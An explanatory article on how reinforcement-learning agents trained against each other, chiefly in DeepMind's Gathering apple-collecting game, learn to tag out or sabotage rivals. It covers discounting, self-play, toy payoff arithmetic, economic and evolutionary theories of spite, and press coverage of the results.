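# How game-playing agents trained against each other learned to remove their rivals

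## Self-play and what counts as removing a rival

When several computer programs learn by trial and error in the same game, some learn to put the others out of action. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (2017), an article by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a well-known case, a game called Gathering. Two players move around a small shared world and score by collecting apples. They can also fire a beam that puts the other player out of the game for a while. The players learn to collect side by side when apples are plentiful, but when apples are scarce, a player learns to shoot the other first and then collect alone.

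The result attracted attention because agents earned reward only for collecting apples, so shooting a rival helped only by leaving more apples for the shooter while the rival was absent. Agents also shot more when apples were scarcer and when their neural networks were larger, which gave them more capacity for complex strategies.

### Agents, rewards and returns

Red and Blue are agents, programs that observe a situation, act, and adjust their behaviour based on their scores. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network whose internal numbers change slightly with each round of training. At every step, the game gives the agent a reward, which is a number (in Gathering, 1 for an apple and 0 otherwise). This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, aims to increase the return, the sum of these rewards over time.

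Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose an agent can pick one apple now and none afterwards, or spend two steps on something that earns nothing and then pick one apple in each of the next two steps. Picking now has a return of 1 whatever the discount. Waiting has a return of γ² + γ³, which is about 1.54 if γ is 0.9 and 0.375 if γ is 0.5. The best policy therefore depends on γ, which the experimenter chooses.

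In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends after any given step. They insist that γ is part of the objective, not a setting to tune for better results. γ matters for removal because any reward from shooting a rival comes later. In the Gathering paper, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used a default γ of 0.99, at which an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now. Agents with a γ closer to 1 learned to shoot more readily than agents that discounted future rewards steeply.

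It may seem odd that an agent can learn to do something that never earns a reward. The method in Gathering, Q-learning, shows how this comes about. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, "max" selects the best action available there, and α sets how large a correction to make. Suppose the agent fires and the rival vanishes, which earns a reward of 0. If the network's estimate for standing alone among the apples is already 10, the target for the shot is 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. With α at 0.1 and an old estimate of 2, the new estimate for firing is 2.79. It keeps rising with further hits because each shot makes the apples available, even though the shot itself earns nothing.

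The agent has to fire before it can learn from firing, and it first does so by chance. Leibo and colleagues' agents began by acting entirely at random and still made a random move one time in ten at the end of the schedule. Other experiments use policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions to favour those that raised the return. With these methods too, an early action can become more likely because of a reward that arrives much later.

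### Who the opponent is during training

People most often call these experiments self-play, meaning that an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term this way. A clear example is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team-combat video game Dota 2. It played 80% of its training games against its newest version and 20% against past ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It played past versions because a narrow set of tricks is enough to beat an agent's immediate predecessor, and an agent that faces no other opponents can forget how to play against different ones.

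Gathering trained its two agents as independent learners, not through self-play in this sense. Each agent trained its own network on its own experience, treated the other as part of the environment, and had no model of how the other was learning. To Red, Blue's progress appears only as a continuing change in how the environment behaves. *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2018) points out that this breaks the underlying algorithms' assumption that the environment's rules are stable, but that the approach often works well in practice anyway. For an independent learner, a rival is in effect another moving object, and getting it out of the way is the same sort of problem as getting round a wall.

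In coevolution, a population of programs compete with each other, the better scorers survive and leave slightly altered offspring, and the cycle repeats. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) explains that this differs from ordinary artificial evolution because an individual's score comes from its encounters with other members of the population and not only from a fixed test. Blondie24, a checkers program, learned this way. Evolution altered the weights of a neural network of fixed design, and each candidate played opponents from the current population. Coevolution also produced the simulated creatures that compete for a cube in the middle of an arena, an early case of bodies obstructing each other.

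These arrangements overlap more than their definitions suggest. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, treat self-play as a special case of competitive coevolution in which the population consists of one program and its predecessors. *MatrixWorld* (2023) also classifies self-play as competitive coevolution. AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, combined self-play with competitive coevolution. Its networks learned by reinforcement while an outer loop replaced the losers' parameters with copies of the winners'. In all these arrangements the opponents can improve together, and each improvement makes the other side's task harder. A series of tasks that arises in this way, without a designer, is called an autocurriculum.

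The word "self-play" is used even more loosely. Albrecht and colleagues separate "policy self-play", in which a policy plays itself, from "algorithm self-play", in which the agents only have to run the same learning algorithm. Gathering is self-play only by the second definition. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosely applies the term to two agents that take turns adapting while the other's policy is frozen. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of planning systems, found that many authors claim self-play even though no policy in their systems obviously plays another version of itself.

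This confusion affects one of the classic cases. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated ants and humanoids to wrestle, race and defend a goal. They call the method self-play, and Zhang and colleagues cite the paper for their definition of the term. Yet in the two games where the players have different jobs, each side had its own policy, because a goalkeeper cannot learn its job as a copy of the striker. Even in a symmetrical race, training against the newest opponent let one agent pull ahead early while the other never recovered, which would be strange if both were the same policy. Bansal and colleagues got steadier results by drawing opponents at random from old versions. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class the whole experiment as independent learning, which seems the better description, although the agents trained against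 old versions.

In another arrangement, only one side learns. The experimenter freezes a trained opponent and trains a new agent to beat it. The new agent's strategy, called an adversarial policy, wins by creating situations that this particular opponent handles badly.

The training arrangement affects how long a method of removing rivals is likely to keep working. A policy that plays itself has its own trick used against it in the next game, so training pushes it to learn a defence. Albrecht and colleagues describe policy self-play as finding and eliminating weaknesses in the same process. Separate learners can also develop defences, but one may fall too far behind to do so. A frozen opponent never adapts, so a trick that works on it once will keep working.

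### Zero-sum and mixed-motive games

Zhang and colleagues define a zero-sum game as one in which the payoffs of all players add up to zero for every combination of strategies. With two players, one side's gain is therefore always the other's loss, so an agent needs no other incentive to remove its rival, provided that the removal lowers the rival's payoff.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version that Leibo and colleagues give, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation therefore has the highest total, 6, compared with 4 when one player defects and 2 when both do. Players still have two reasons to defect. One is greed, since defecting against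 a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3. The other is fear, since a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 by defecting too and 0 by cooperating.

In Gathering, no single action counts as defecting. To have the orchard to itself, an agent must learn to find its rival, line up the beam and hit it. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game over many steps in which the payoffs of a dilemma attach to whole policies rather than single moves. Cooperation then becomes a matter of degree, which they measured by how often an agent used the beam.

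The Sumo game of Bansal and colleagues is almost zero-sum. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000, but a draw gives both −1,000. A wrestler that avoids falling over but only draws scores no better than one that loses, so each side has a reason to defeat the other.

### Removal as the goal and removal as a means

Removing a rival means stopping an opponent from acting or scoring, either temporarily or permanently. Reaching an apple first does not count, because the rival can still go for the next one.

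In some games, the goal is to remove the opponent. A checkers player wins by capturing the opponent's pieces or leaving the opponent without a legal move, and players in a shooting match try to shoot each other. In sumo, a player wins by knocking the opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. An agent that learns to do these things has learned the game, and there is little to explain beyond how well it plays.

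Gathering is different, and so is Run to Goal, a race from the same set of experiments as Sumo. Two bodies start face to face, and the first to reach the goal on its far side wins. The rules don't reward contact, so if a runner tackles its opponent, it does so because an opponent on the ground can't reach the goal. Cases like this are more instructive because the rules only made removal possible, and the agent had to learn that it was useful.

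One can tell the two apart by checking whether the reward rule gives anything for the opponent's exit itself. The answer is clear for checkers and Gathering, but less clear for a relative reward, which depends on doing better than others. Such a reward increases when an opponent fails for any reason, even though it has no term for tackling, shooting or crashing. Most of these games still belong with removal as a means, because the designer intended a contest of skill and the score does not specify how an agent gets ahead.

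Designers may also foresee an act that they don't reward. Leibo and colleagues put the beam in the game and set out to test whether scarcity would lead to conflict. This is quite different from specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system satisfying the letter of a task without solving it as its designers wished.

The classic cases contain five means of removal:

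1. **Tagging out.** A move inside the game suspends the opponent for a set time, as the beam does in Gathering. The designers supplied the move, and the agent has to learn when it pays.
2. **Exclusion from a resource.** The rival can still move and act but cannot get at whatever earns the reward, because another agent keeps it away.
3. **Physical blocking.** In a simulation with weight and friction, one body obstructs, topples or pins another. There is no special action for this, only the ordinary use of limbs.
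4. **Inducing malfunction.** The agent creates a situation that the opponent's policy handles badly, and the opponent then fails through its own actions. The agent may not need to touch it at all.
5. **Stopping the opponent's program.** The agent's moves crash or halt the software that plays the other side. The opponent loses because it no longer produces any moves, whatever its position on the board.

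## When removing a rival raises an agent's own score

An agent in Gathering picks no apples while it lines up its beam to shoot a rival. Shooting therefore raises its score only if it picks enough extra apples while the rival is away to make up for those it missed. A small model can illustrate when that happens. The model and its round numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Leibo and colleagues.

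### A model of scarcity

Suppose apples appear at a rate of s per step and one agent can pick at most m per step. Two agents split the apples evenly, so each picks s/2 per step, or m if s/2 is more than it can manage. An agent on its own picks s per step, again up to m. Tagging takes k steps, during which the shooter picks nothing, and it removes the rival for N steps. Removal pays when

N[min(s, m) − min(s/2, m)] > k · min(s/2, m)

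where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The left side is the number of extra apples the shooter picks while alone. The right side is the number it gives up while aiming.

Take m = 0.5, k = 5 and N = 25. In a poor orchard, with s = 0.2, each agent picks 0.1 apples per step with the rival present and 0.2 alone. The shooter gains 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 apples and gives up 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so over the 30 steps it ends up with 5 apples instead of 3. In a rich orchard, with s = 1.2, an agent picks 0.5 per step whether or not the rival is there, because it can't pick any faster. Shooting therefore gains it nothing and loses it 2.5 apples. Leibo and colleagues give much the same reason why their agents did not learn to shoot when apples were very plentiful: the apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

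With these numbers, the break-even point is 2mN/(N + k), or about 0.83 apples per step. Below s = 0.5, where one agent could pick everything, s drops out of the condition, and shooting raises the agent's score whenever N is larger than k. Making a poor orchard even poorer shrinks the gain from shooting, from 5 apples at s = 0.5 to 2 apples at s = 0.2, because there is less to take.

Scarcity also depends on how fast the agents pick. If training doubles their picking speed to m = 1, the rich orchard (s = 1.2) no longer grows enough for both. Each agent now picks 0.6 apples per step when both are present and 1 when alone, so an agent that shoots its rival gains 10 apples and gives up 3. The agents now have a reason to fight, even though the orchard is the same.

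The shooter's gain is a poor measure of the rival's loss. The rival has the orchard to itself while the shooter aims, then collects nothing for 25 steps. At s = 0.2, the rival ends up with 1 apple instead of 3, so it loses 2, the same number the shooter gains. At s = 0.8, the shooter gains half an apple and the rival loses 9.5. An agent that learns only from its own score has a reason to shoot in both cases.

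### Delay and discounting

The calculation so far leaves out discounting. The cost of a shot falls in the first five steps, and the gain is spread over the 25 steps after that. With a discount factor γ, the two sides for the poor orchard become

gain = 0.1 × (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹)

cost = 0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)

At γ = 0.99, the gain is about 2.1 and the loss about 0.5, so the shot is still worth taking. At γ = 0.5, the gain is about 0.006 and the loss about 0.19, so it is not. The gain and loss are equal at a γ of about 0.87.

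Keeping the rival out for longer barely helps an impatient agent. Even if the rival never came back, the shot would be worthwhile only if γ⁵ were more than one half, which again means a γ above about 0.87. A quicker shot would help more. If tagging took one step instead of five, any γ above roughly one half would be enough. An agent's skill with the beam and its patience can therefore partly substitute for each other.

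### What the model leaves out

In the model, every shot succeeds, but in Gathering a player has to hit its rival twice to remove it, and an agent that has just started training will mostly miss. If each attempt means forgoing 0.5 apples and a success brings 2.5, shooting raises the agent's score on average only when more than one attempt in five succeeds. An agent may therefore learn early not to use the beam, even in an orchard where an accurate agent would gain from using it.

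The rival in the model also never shoots back. Suppose it can. Over 60 steps in the poor orchard, two peaceful agents pick 6 apples each. An agent that shoots a peaceful rival, and shoots it again as soon as it returns, picks 10 while the rival picks 2. If both try to shoot, spend the same five steps aiming and take turns winning, each picks 5. Both motives in the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear, are therefore present. Greed is a reason to shoot a peaceful rival, because the agent gets 10 apples instead of 6, and fear is a reason to shoot an aggressive one, because it gets 5 instead of 2. Leibo and colleagues describe the same turn-taking in Gathering, where two aggressive players typically alternate in tagging each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Retaliation lowers the gain from shooting, but shooting is still the better reply to a rival that shoots.

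The model also treats an apple that nobody picks as lost, whereas in Gathering it stays where it is. An agent may therefore lose less by stopping to aim, because apples that the rival hasn't taken are still there afterwards. But a large pile lets both agents pick at full speed for a while even if new apples are slow to appear. Removing the rival then gains the agent nothing until the pile would have run out, and discounting shrinks that later gain.

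Finally, the model has only two agents. With n agents in a poor orchard, each picks s/n per step, and removing one raises everyone else's share to s/(n − 1). Only the shooter loses anything by shooting, but the other survivors gain the same larger share. A shot therefore raises the shooter's score only if N > k(n − 1). With k = 5 and N = 25, it raises the score in a group of up to five agents, leaves it unchanged with six and lowers it with seven or more.

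### Scoring by comparison

Other agents earn a relative reward. Karl Sims's evolved creatures, for example, were scored on how close they were to a cube compared with their opponent. Under a relative reward, how much an agent gains from a harmful act depends on the size of the group.

Let an agent's standing be its own score minus the average score of the other n − 1 agents. Suppose that some act costs the agent c and costs one rival h, and leaves everyone else alone. The agent's own score falls by c. The total of the others falls by h, so their average falls by h/(n − 1). The change in standing is

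−c + h/(n − 1)

which is positive when h > c(n − 1). It makes no difference if the average includes the agent itself. The group average then falls by (c + h)/n, and the requirement that this exceed c again comes out as h > c(n − 1).

An agent's standing here is its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. With two agents, an act that lowers the actor's score by c and the rival's by h raises the actor's standing whenever h is larger than c. With ten agents, an act that hits only one rival raises the actor's standing only if h is more than nine times c, because the loss is averaged over nine rivals. If the act lowers every rival's score by h, their average also falls by h, so h only has to be larger than c, however big the group.

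With two agents, a reward equal to one's own apples minus the rival's is zero-sum. The next table shows how much a single successful shot changes an agent's reward in the orchard, compared with a peaceful tie. It covers both this reward and a prize for whoever has more apples after 30 steps.

| Reward | Poor orchard (s = 0.2) | In between (s = 0.8) | Rich orchard (s = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own apples | +2 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
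| Own apples minus the rival's | +4 | +10 | +10 |
| Prize for having more apples | Tie becomes a win | Tie becomes a win | Tie becomes a win |

In the rich orchard, an agent that shoots its rival picks 12.5 apples instead of 15, while the rival picks only 2.5. Abundance therefore removes the motive to shoot when each agent is rewarded only for its own apples. Under the zero-sum reward, an agent has more reason to shoot in the rich orchard than in the poor one, because its rival has more apples to lose.

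### Prizes for rank

A reward for rank depends only on the order of the scores. An agent that is well ahead gains nothing by hurting a rival, while one that is just behind can get the full reward for a higher rank by doing a small amount of harm. An agent rewarded for its score relative to the average can benefit equally from hurting any rival, but an agent rewarded for rank benefits only from hurting one that is above it or might overtake it.

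Economists have studied this problem in workplaces, where employees compete for promotion. *Sabotage in contests* (Modak Chowdhury and Gurtler, 2015) defines sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. According to the paper, most sabotage targets the most able contestant, as one would expect if only the contestants' ranking matters.

A larger prize also makes sabotage more worthwhile. Suppose two workers compete for a promotion and one of them can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by spoiling the other's work. The sabotage is worth 10 if the winner earns 100 more than the loser, but only 2 if the winner earns 20 more. A worker who considers the effort and risk equivalent to losing 5 would sabotage in the first case but not the second. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used similar reasoning to argue that firms that reward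 employees by comparing them with one another might want to narrow pay gaps, because this reduces uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm. He thought it far from obvious that equal pay improves morale, as managers usually claim, since the better workers may resent it.

But the same gap in pay also gives people a reason to work. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment with repeated contests, people worked harder and sabotaged more when the difference between the prizes was larger. They did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage". That remedy relies on how people feel about the word, so there is no reason to expect it to work on an agent that learns only from a numerical score.

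Large groups offer some protection against sabotage. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) studies lobbyists who can either improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. It concludes that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon because it has a positive externality. Damaging one rival helps all the remaining contestants, but only the saboteur spends resources on it. The factor n − 1 in the orchard and in the formula for standing arises for the same reason.

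### Selection in a small population

In all of these cases, the comparison is part of the reward, but selection can introduce one even if the reward has none. Suppose an experimenter runs the rich orchard with two programs, scores each by its own apples, and then replaces the lower scorer with a copy of the higher. The shooter finishes with 12.5 apples and its peaceful rival with 2.5, so the experimenter copies the shooter. The shooter has 2.5 fewer apples than it would have had without shooting, and a reinforcement learner trained only on its own score would learn to stop. Selection still favours shooting because the program with more apples survives.

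Always keeping the higher scorer can leave every program worse off. In the rich orchard, two peaceful programs pick 30 apples each in 60 steps. Two shooters that take turns removing each other pick 12.5 each, less than half as many. But when a peaceful newcomer meets a shooter, the newcomer picks only 5 apples and the shooter picks 25, so the experimenter discards the newcomer.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, worked out the general theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that resists replacement by a rare alternative once a whole population has adopted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith's standard version assumes an infinite population, where one individual can't noticeably affect the others' payoffs. Schaffer extended the idea to finite populations and found that a player with a stable strategy acts both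 to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors'. He called this behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it grows stronger as the population shrinks. The condition h > c(n − 1) has the same tendency, since the harm needed to justify any given cost increases without limit as n grows.

Schaffer then applied the idea to business. Economists had argued that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profit, a conjecture associated with Milton Friedman. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this can fail when firms have market power, meaning that one firm's decisions affect the others' profits. Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one floods the market, which cuts its own profit to 8 and its competitor's to 5. The aggressive firm is now less likely to survive than before, but more likely than its competitor.

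Biologists reached a similar condition through genetics. W. D. Hamilton's rule is that natural selection favours an act when −C + RB > 0, where C is how much the act reduces the actor's reproduction, B is how much it increases the recipient's, and R is the relatedness between them. Hamilton used the word spite for acts that harm both the actor and the recipient. B is negative for these acts, so they can spread only if R is negative too. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) recounts that Hamilton suggested measuring genetic similarity against the average of the whole population, including the actor. The actor is more similar to itself than to anyone else, so the others fall slightly below the average, and in a population of n their relatedness to the actor is −1/(n − 1). Substituting this for R,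 −h for B and c for C gives h > c(n − 1) again.

Patel and colleagues accept the arithmetic but think that "spite" is the wrong word. In a population of constant size, other offspring fill the places that the actor and its victim lose, and some of those offspring are the actor's own. Suppose the act leaves the actor with one fewer surviving offspring and the victim with six fewer, opening seven places. In a population of five, the actor gets back a fifth of them, or 1.4, for a net gain of 0.4. In a population of ten, it gets back 0.7, for a net loss of 0.3. When the act spreads, it does so because it benefits the actor, which on their account makes it selfish. Real spite, they argue, requires the actor to choose victims that are less closely related to it than the individuals who benefit from their absence.

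Patel and colleagues' main example is a kind of exclusion. Some biologists had proposed that animals spitefully defend more territory than they need, to keep others away from food. Patel and colleagues reworked the mathematical model behind this idea and got the same best territory size, 1/(an), where n is the population size and a is the reduction in offspring for each extra unit of territory. Halving the population therefore doubles the best size. But they found that the extra territory makes up for the lost offspring by reducing the competition that the owner's other offspring face.

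This disagreement is partly about what to count. The shooter in the rich orchard gives up some apples to make its rival lose more, which matches Schaffer's use of "spiteful", but it gains if one counts the copies the experimenter makes of it. This matters to anyone who trains agents, because an act can lower an agent's score in the game while raising its success under selection, or the reverse.

The experimenter's selection rule also matters. Suppose eight programs play the rich orchard in four pairs, and only one of them shoots. The shooter gets 12.5 apples, its victim gets 2.5 and the other six get 15 each. If the experimenter copies only the top scorers, the shooter loses to the six programs that left each other alone. If the experimenter deletes only the lowest scorer, the victim is deleted and the shooter survives. Had nobody shot, all eight would have tied, and the shooter would have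 had a one-in-eight chance of deletion. Under this rule, shooting lowers the shooter's chance of deletion in a population of any size.

n is therefore the number of competitors for the same places, which may be far smaller than the whole population. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) examined a standard equation in evolutionary theory, under which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population as a whole. That equation rules out spite, so they proposed a version in which selection acts on local outcomes. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) attributes many earlier findings that selection favours spite to an unstated assumption that competition is local. Competition can also be local in a training run with a thousand programs. If the run pits them against each other in pairs and overwrites each loser with a copy of the winner,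 n is 2, and a program can spread by any act that lowers its opponent's score more than its own.

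## Tagging a rival out in DeepMind's apple-gathering game

Leibo and colleagues built Gathering to study how two self-interested learners treat each other under different conditions. They kept the agents simple because they were not trying to produce a strong player. They varied how fast apples grew back, how long a player stayed out of the game after a rival shot it, and a few properties of the agents.

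### The rules of Gathering

The game is played on a two-dimensional grid, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, both players choose one of eight actions: move forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. A player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. The apple then disappears and grows back after a set number of steps, called the respawn time.

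The beam runs straight ahead of the player. A player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps, the removal time, and then returns. The shooter earns nothing for a hit, and the target loses only the time it spends out of the game.

Each player sees only up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can't see behind itself, so a player picking apples may not notice a rival lining up a shot.

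### How the agents learned

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the agent's current view as an image and outputs an estimate Q for each of the eight actions. The agent corrected these estimates with the Q-learning rule explained earlier, using only its own experience. Red therefore learned from its own view of the map and the apples it collected, not from Blue's score.

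Picking an apple earns a point at once, but removing a rival takes several steps that earn none. An agent learns to take those steps as the value of the apples picked afterwards is passed back through its estimates, one step at a time. In the earlier example, standing alone among the apples was worth 10, so the estimate for the shot that removed the rival moved towards 9.9. Once that estimate has risen, the estimate for the first of the two hits moves towards 9.8, and the estimate for the turn that lined up the beam moves towards 9.7. If continuing to pick apples beside Blue is worth only 8, Red will now turn to face Blue.

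The same weights produce all of a network's estimates, so it can't correct one without affecting others. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the average squared gap between the old estimates and their targets, over a random sample of stored experiences. By default, Leibo and colleagues kept only the latest 100,000 steps, or about 100 episodes. Blue is learning too, so Red's stored experiences need to stay current. If Blue starts to dodge, Red learns about it only as games against the dodging Blue replace earlier ones.

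The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network had about 34,000 adjustable weights.

### Scarce apples and long removals

In the main experiment, Leibo and colleagues trained agents under many combinations of respawn time and removal time. After 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, they measured how often the agents fired. They divided the number of shots by the time both players were in the game. Without this correction, long removals would make agents look more peaceful than they were, since a lone player has nobody to shoot.

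The agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when tagged players stayed out of the game longer, as the arithmetic in the previous section would suggest. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always went up.

Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict-cost" because the victim loses more when removed for longer. The shooter also gets more time alone with the apples. Agents might fire more under long removals because they have more to gain from attacking or because they have more to lose from leaving a rival in play, and the rate of fire doesn't show which.

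### Patience, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues then varied three properties of the agents. The first was the discount factor. More patient agents shot more, except where apples were very plentiful.

The second was the size of the store of past experience, which they raised from 100,000 steps to a million. Agents with the larger store shot less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gives an agent more experience of its rival's behaviour, which helps it dodge more than it helps it aim. An agent wastes time by firing if most of its shots miss.

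Another possible explanation is that the agent learned from outdated games. A store of a million steps goes back about 1,000 episodes, so much of it describes a rival that has since changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, warn that such outdated experience often confuses independent learners. An agent that learns from it may aim at where its rival used to go. It would then shoot less because it had learned less well, rather than because its rival had learned to dodge.

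The third property was the number of hidden units in the network, which Leibo and colleagues say may be interpreted as the agent's "cognitive capacity". Agents with larger networks shot more. The proposed reason is that shooting is harder to learn than picking apples. An agent can mostly ignore its rival while picking, but to remove the rival it has to track a moving target, face it and hit it twice. A small network may not be able to represent that skill well enough for shooting to increase the agent's reward.

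This explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues did not test it by making the beam easier or harder to aim. If they are right, a wider beam should narrow the gap between small and large networks. The gap should also stop growing once both networks are large enough to learn to aim, so we can't assume the trend continues for much larger networks. Small networks may also be able to learn to aim with more training.

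### From trained policies to a payoff table

No single move in Gathering counts as defecting, so Leibo and colleagues had to use the agents' learned policies to work out the rewards for cooperating and defecting.

They took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals, which fired little, and treated them as cooperators. They treated policies trained with scarce apples and long removals, which fired a lot, as defectors. They then drew policies from the two sets, had them play each other for an episode and recorded the scores. After enough repetitions, the averages settled into four payoffs:

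- **R**, what each player gets when two cooperators meet
- **P**, what each player gets when two defectors meet
- **T**, what a defector gets against a cooperator
- **S**, what a cooperator gets against a defector

They produced a separate table for each combination of respawn time and removal time that they tested. A table counts as a social dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, if 2R is larger than T + S, and if there is at least one reason to defect. The reason can be greed (T is larger than R) or fear (P is larger than S). The paper uses three standard games to illustrate the possibilities:

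| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed only |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear only |

In Chicken, a player does better by giving way if its opponent defects, while in Stag Hunt, a player has no reason to defect if it trusts its partner to cooperate.

Some settings of Gathering produced no dilemma, but most of those that did produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent scored more by attacking a peaceful rival (T) than when both were peaceful (R), because removing the rival meant it could take all the apples. Against an attacker, an agent scored more by attacking too (P) than by staying peaceful (S), because two attackers took turns alone in the orchard, while a peaceful player never got a turn alone.

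The condition 2R > T + S means that a one-sided attack must lower the players' combined score. The rules of Gathering make this likely, because an apple starts to grow back only after somebody has picked it. While one player is out, some apples stay unpicked for longer, so their replacements grow later.

The way Leibo and colleagues sorted the policies weakens this result. They formally define cooperators and defectors by how much they fire, with a threshold for each, but in practice they sorted policies by training conditions. A policy trained among scarce apples may differ from one trained among plentiful apples in more than its use of the beam. For instance, it may be better at finding the next apple in a nearly empty orchard. When the two meet in a poor orchard, the "defector" may score more partly because it is used to poor orchards, in which case the table would overstate both greed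 and fear.

Wang and colleagues proposed another way of producing cooperators and defectors for the same game. They train both kinds of policy in the same unchanged orchard, but add a share of the other player's reward to each agent's own. With a share of 0, an agent learns only from its own apples, and with a share of 1 it learns from the total. They also blend the two kinds in different proportions to get policies in between. They caution that the scale only ranks policies, so a policy rated 0.6 is more cooperative than one rated 0.3, but not twice as cooperative.

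Another difficulty is that the cooperators and defectors in the payoff table came from different conditions, so they had never trained together. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), some of the same researchers showed why this might matter. They trained pairs of independent learners in a game of laser tag, where two hits send the target back to a starting point and earn the shooter 1 point. They repeated the training several times, then swapped partners between runs. Agents that had not trained together scored 34.2% less than those that had on the smallest map, and 71.7% less on the largest.

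Lanctot and colleagues also tested a version of Gathering without tagging, where the loss was only 0.3%. So policies for picking apples worked about as well with unfamiliar opponents, while policies for shooting depended heavily on the opponent. The original Gathering involves both skills. An attacker in the payoff table may have hit an unfamiliar rival less often than its training partner, which would make T too low. But a policy that trained with a peaceful partner may never have learned to dodge, which would make T too high. The table is therefore a safer guide to the kind of dilemma than to the size of the payoffs.

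### Hunting together in Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues tested the same kind of agent in a second game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward. The reward is larger if both are within it, on the premise that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers, while a lone wolf may lose it.

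Defection in Wolfpack means hunting alone. The researchers measured it with a lone-wolf rate, which is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. If both wolves are present at 70 captures out of 100, the average is 1.7 and the lone-wolf rate is 0.3. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for joint captures was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Some wolves learned to meet up first and then go after the prey together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

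Payoff tables for Wolfpack included all three dilemmas, among them Prisoner's Dilemmas like those in Gathering. Network size had opposite effects on cooperation in the two games, even though their payoff tables can look the same. Larger networks shot more in Gathering but hunted alone less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues again explain this by difficulty, since in both games the larger network did more of whatever was harder to learn. In Wolfpack that was joint hunting, which requires a wolf to take account of where its partner is, while a lone wolf only has to catch the prey.

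The researchers' main argument for studying sequential social dilemmas is that a payoff table gives the value of cooperating and defecting only for an agent that can already do both. The table leaves out how hard each is to learn, which can determine which one a learning agent ends up doing.

### "Highly aggressive" agents in the press

The press mostly reported the half of the network-size result that came from Gathering. ScienceAlert covered the experiment in February 2017, and OODA Loop reposted part of the story that year under its original headline, *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations*. Another example is HuffPost UK's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*.

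The paper uses "highly aggressive" to describe policies that fired often after training with scarce apples or long removals. The phrase "stressful situations" has a less clear basis there. The agents had no measure of losing, although ScienceAlert told readers that the system turned aggressive when it "feels like it's about to lose". Each agent learned from the apples it collected, and neither its reward nor its learning rule included its rival's score.

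The story also wrongly described two agents that were peaceful until the apples began to dwindle. Leibo and colleagues compared agents that had trained under different respawn times, and those trained where apples were scarce learned to shoot over thousands of games. DeepMind's own article may have encouraged the misreading, since Leibo and colleagues wrote there that the agents learn to tag "as the number of apples is reduced".

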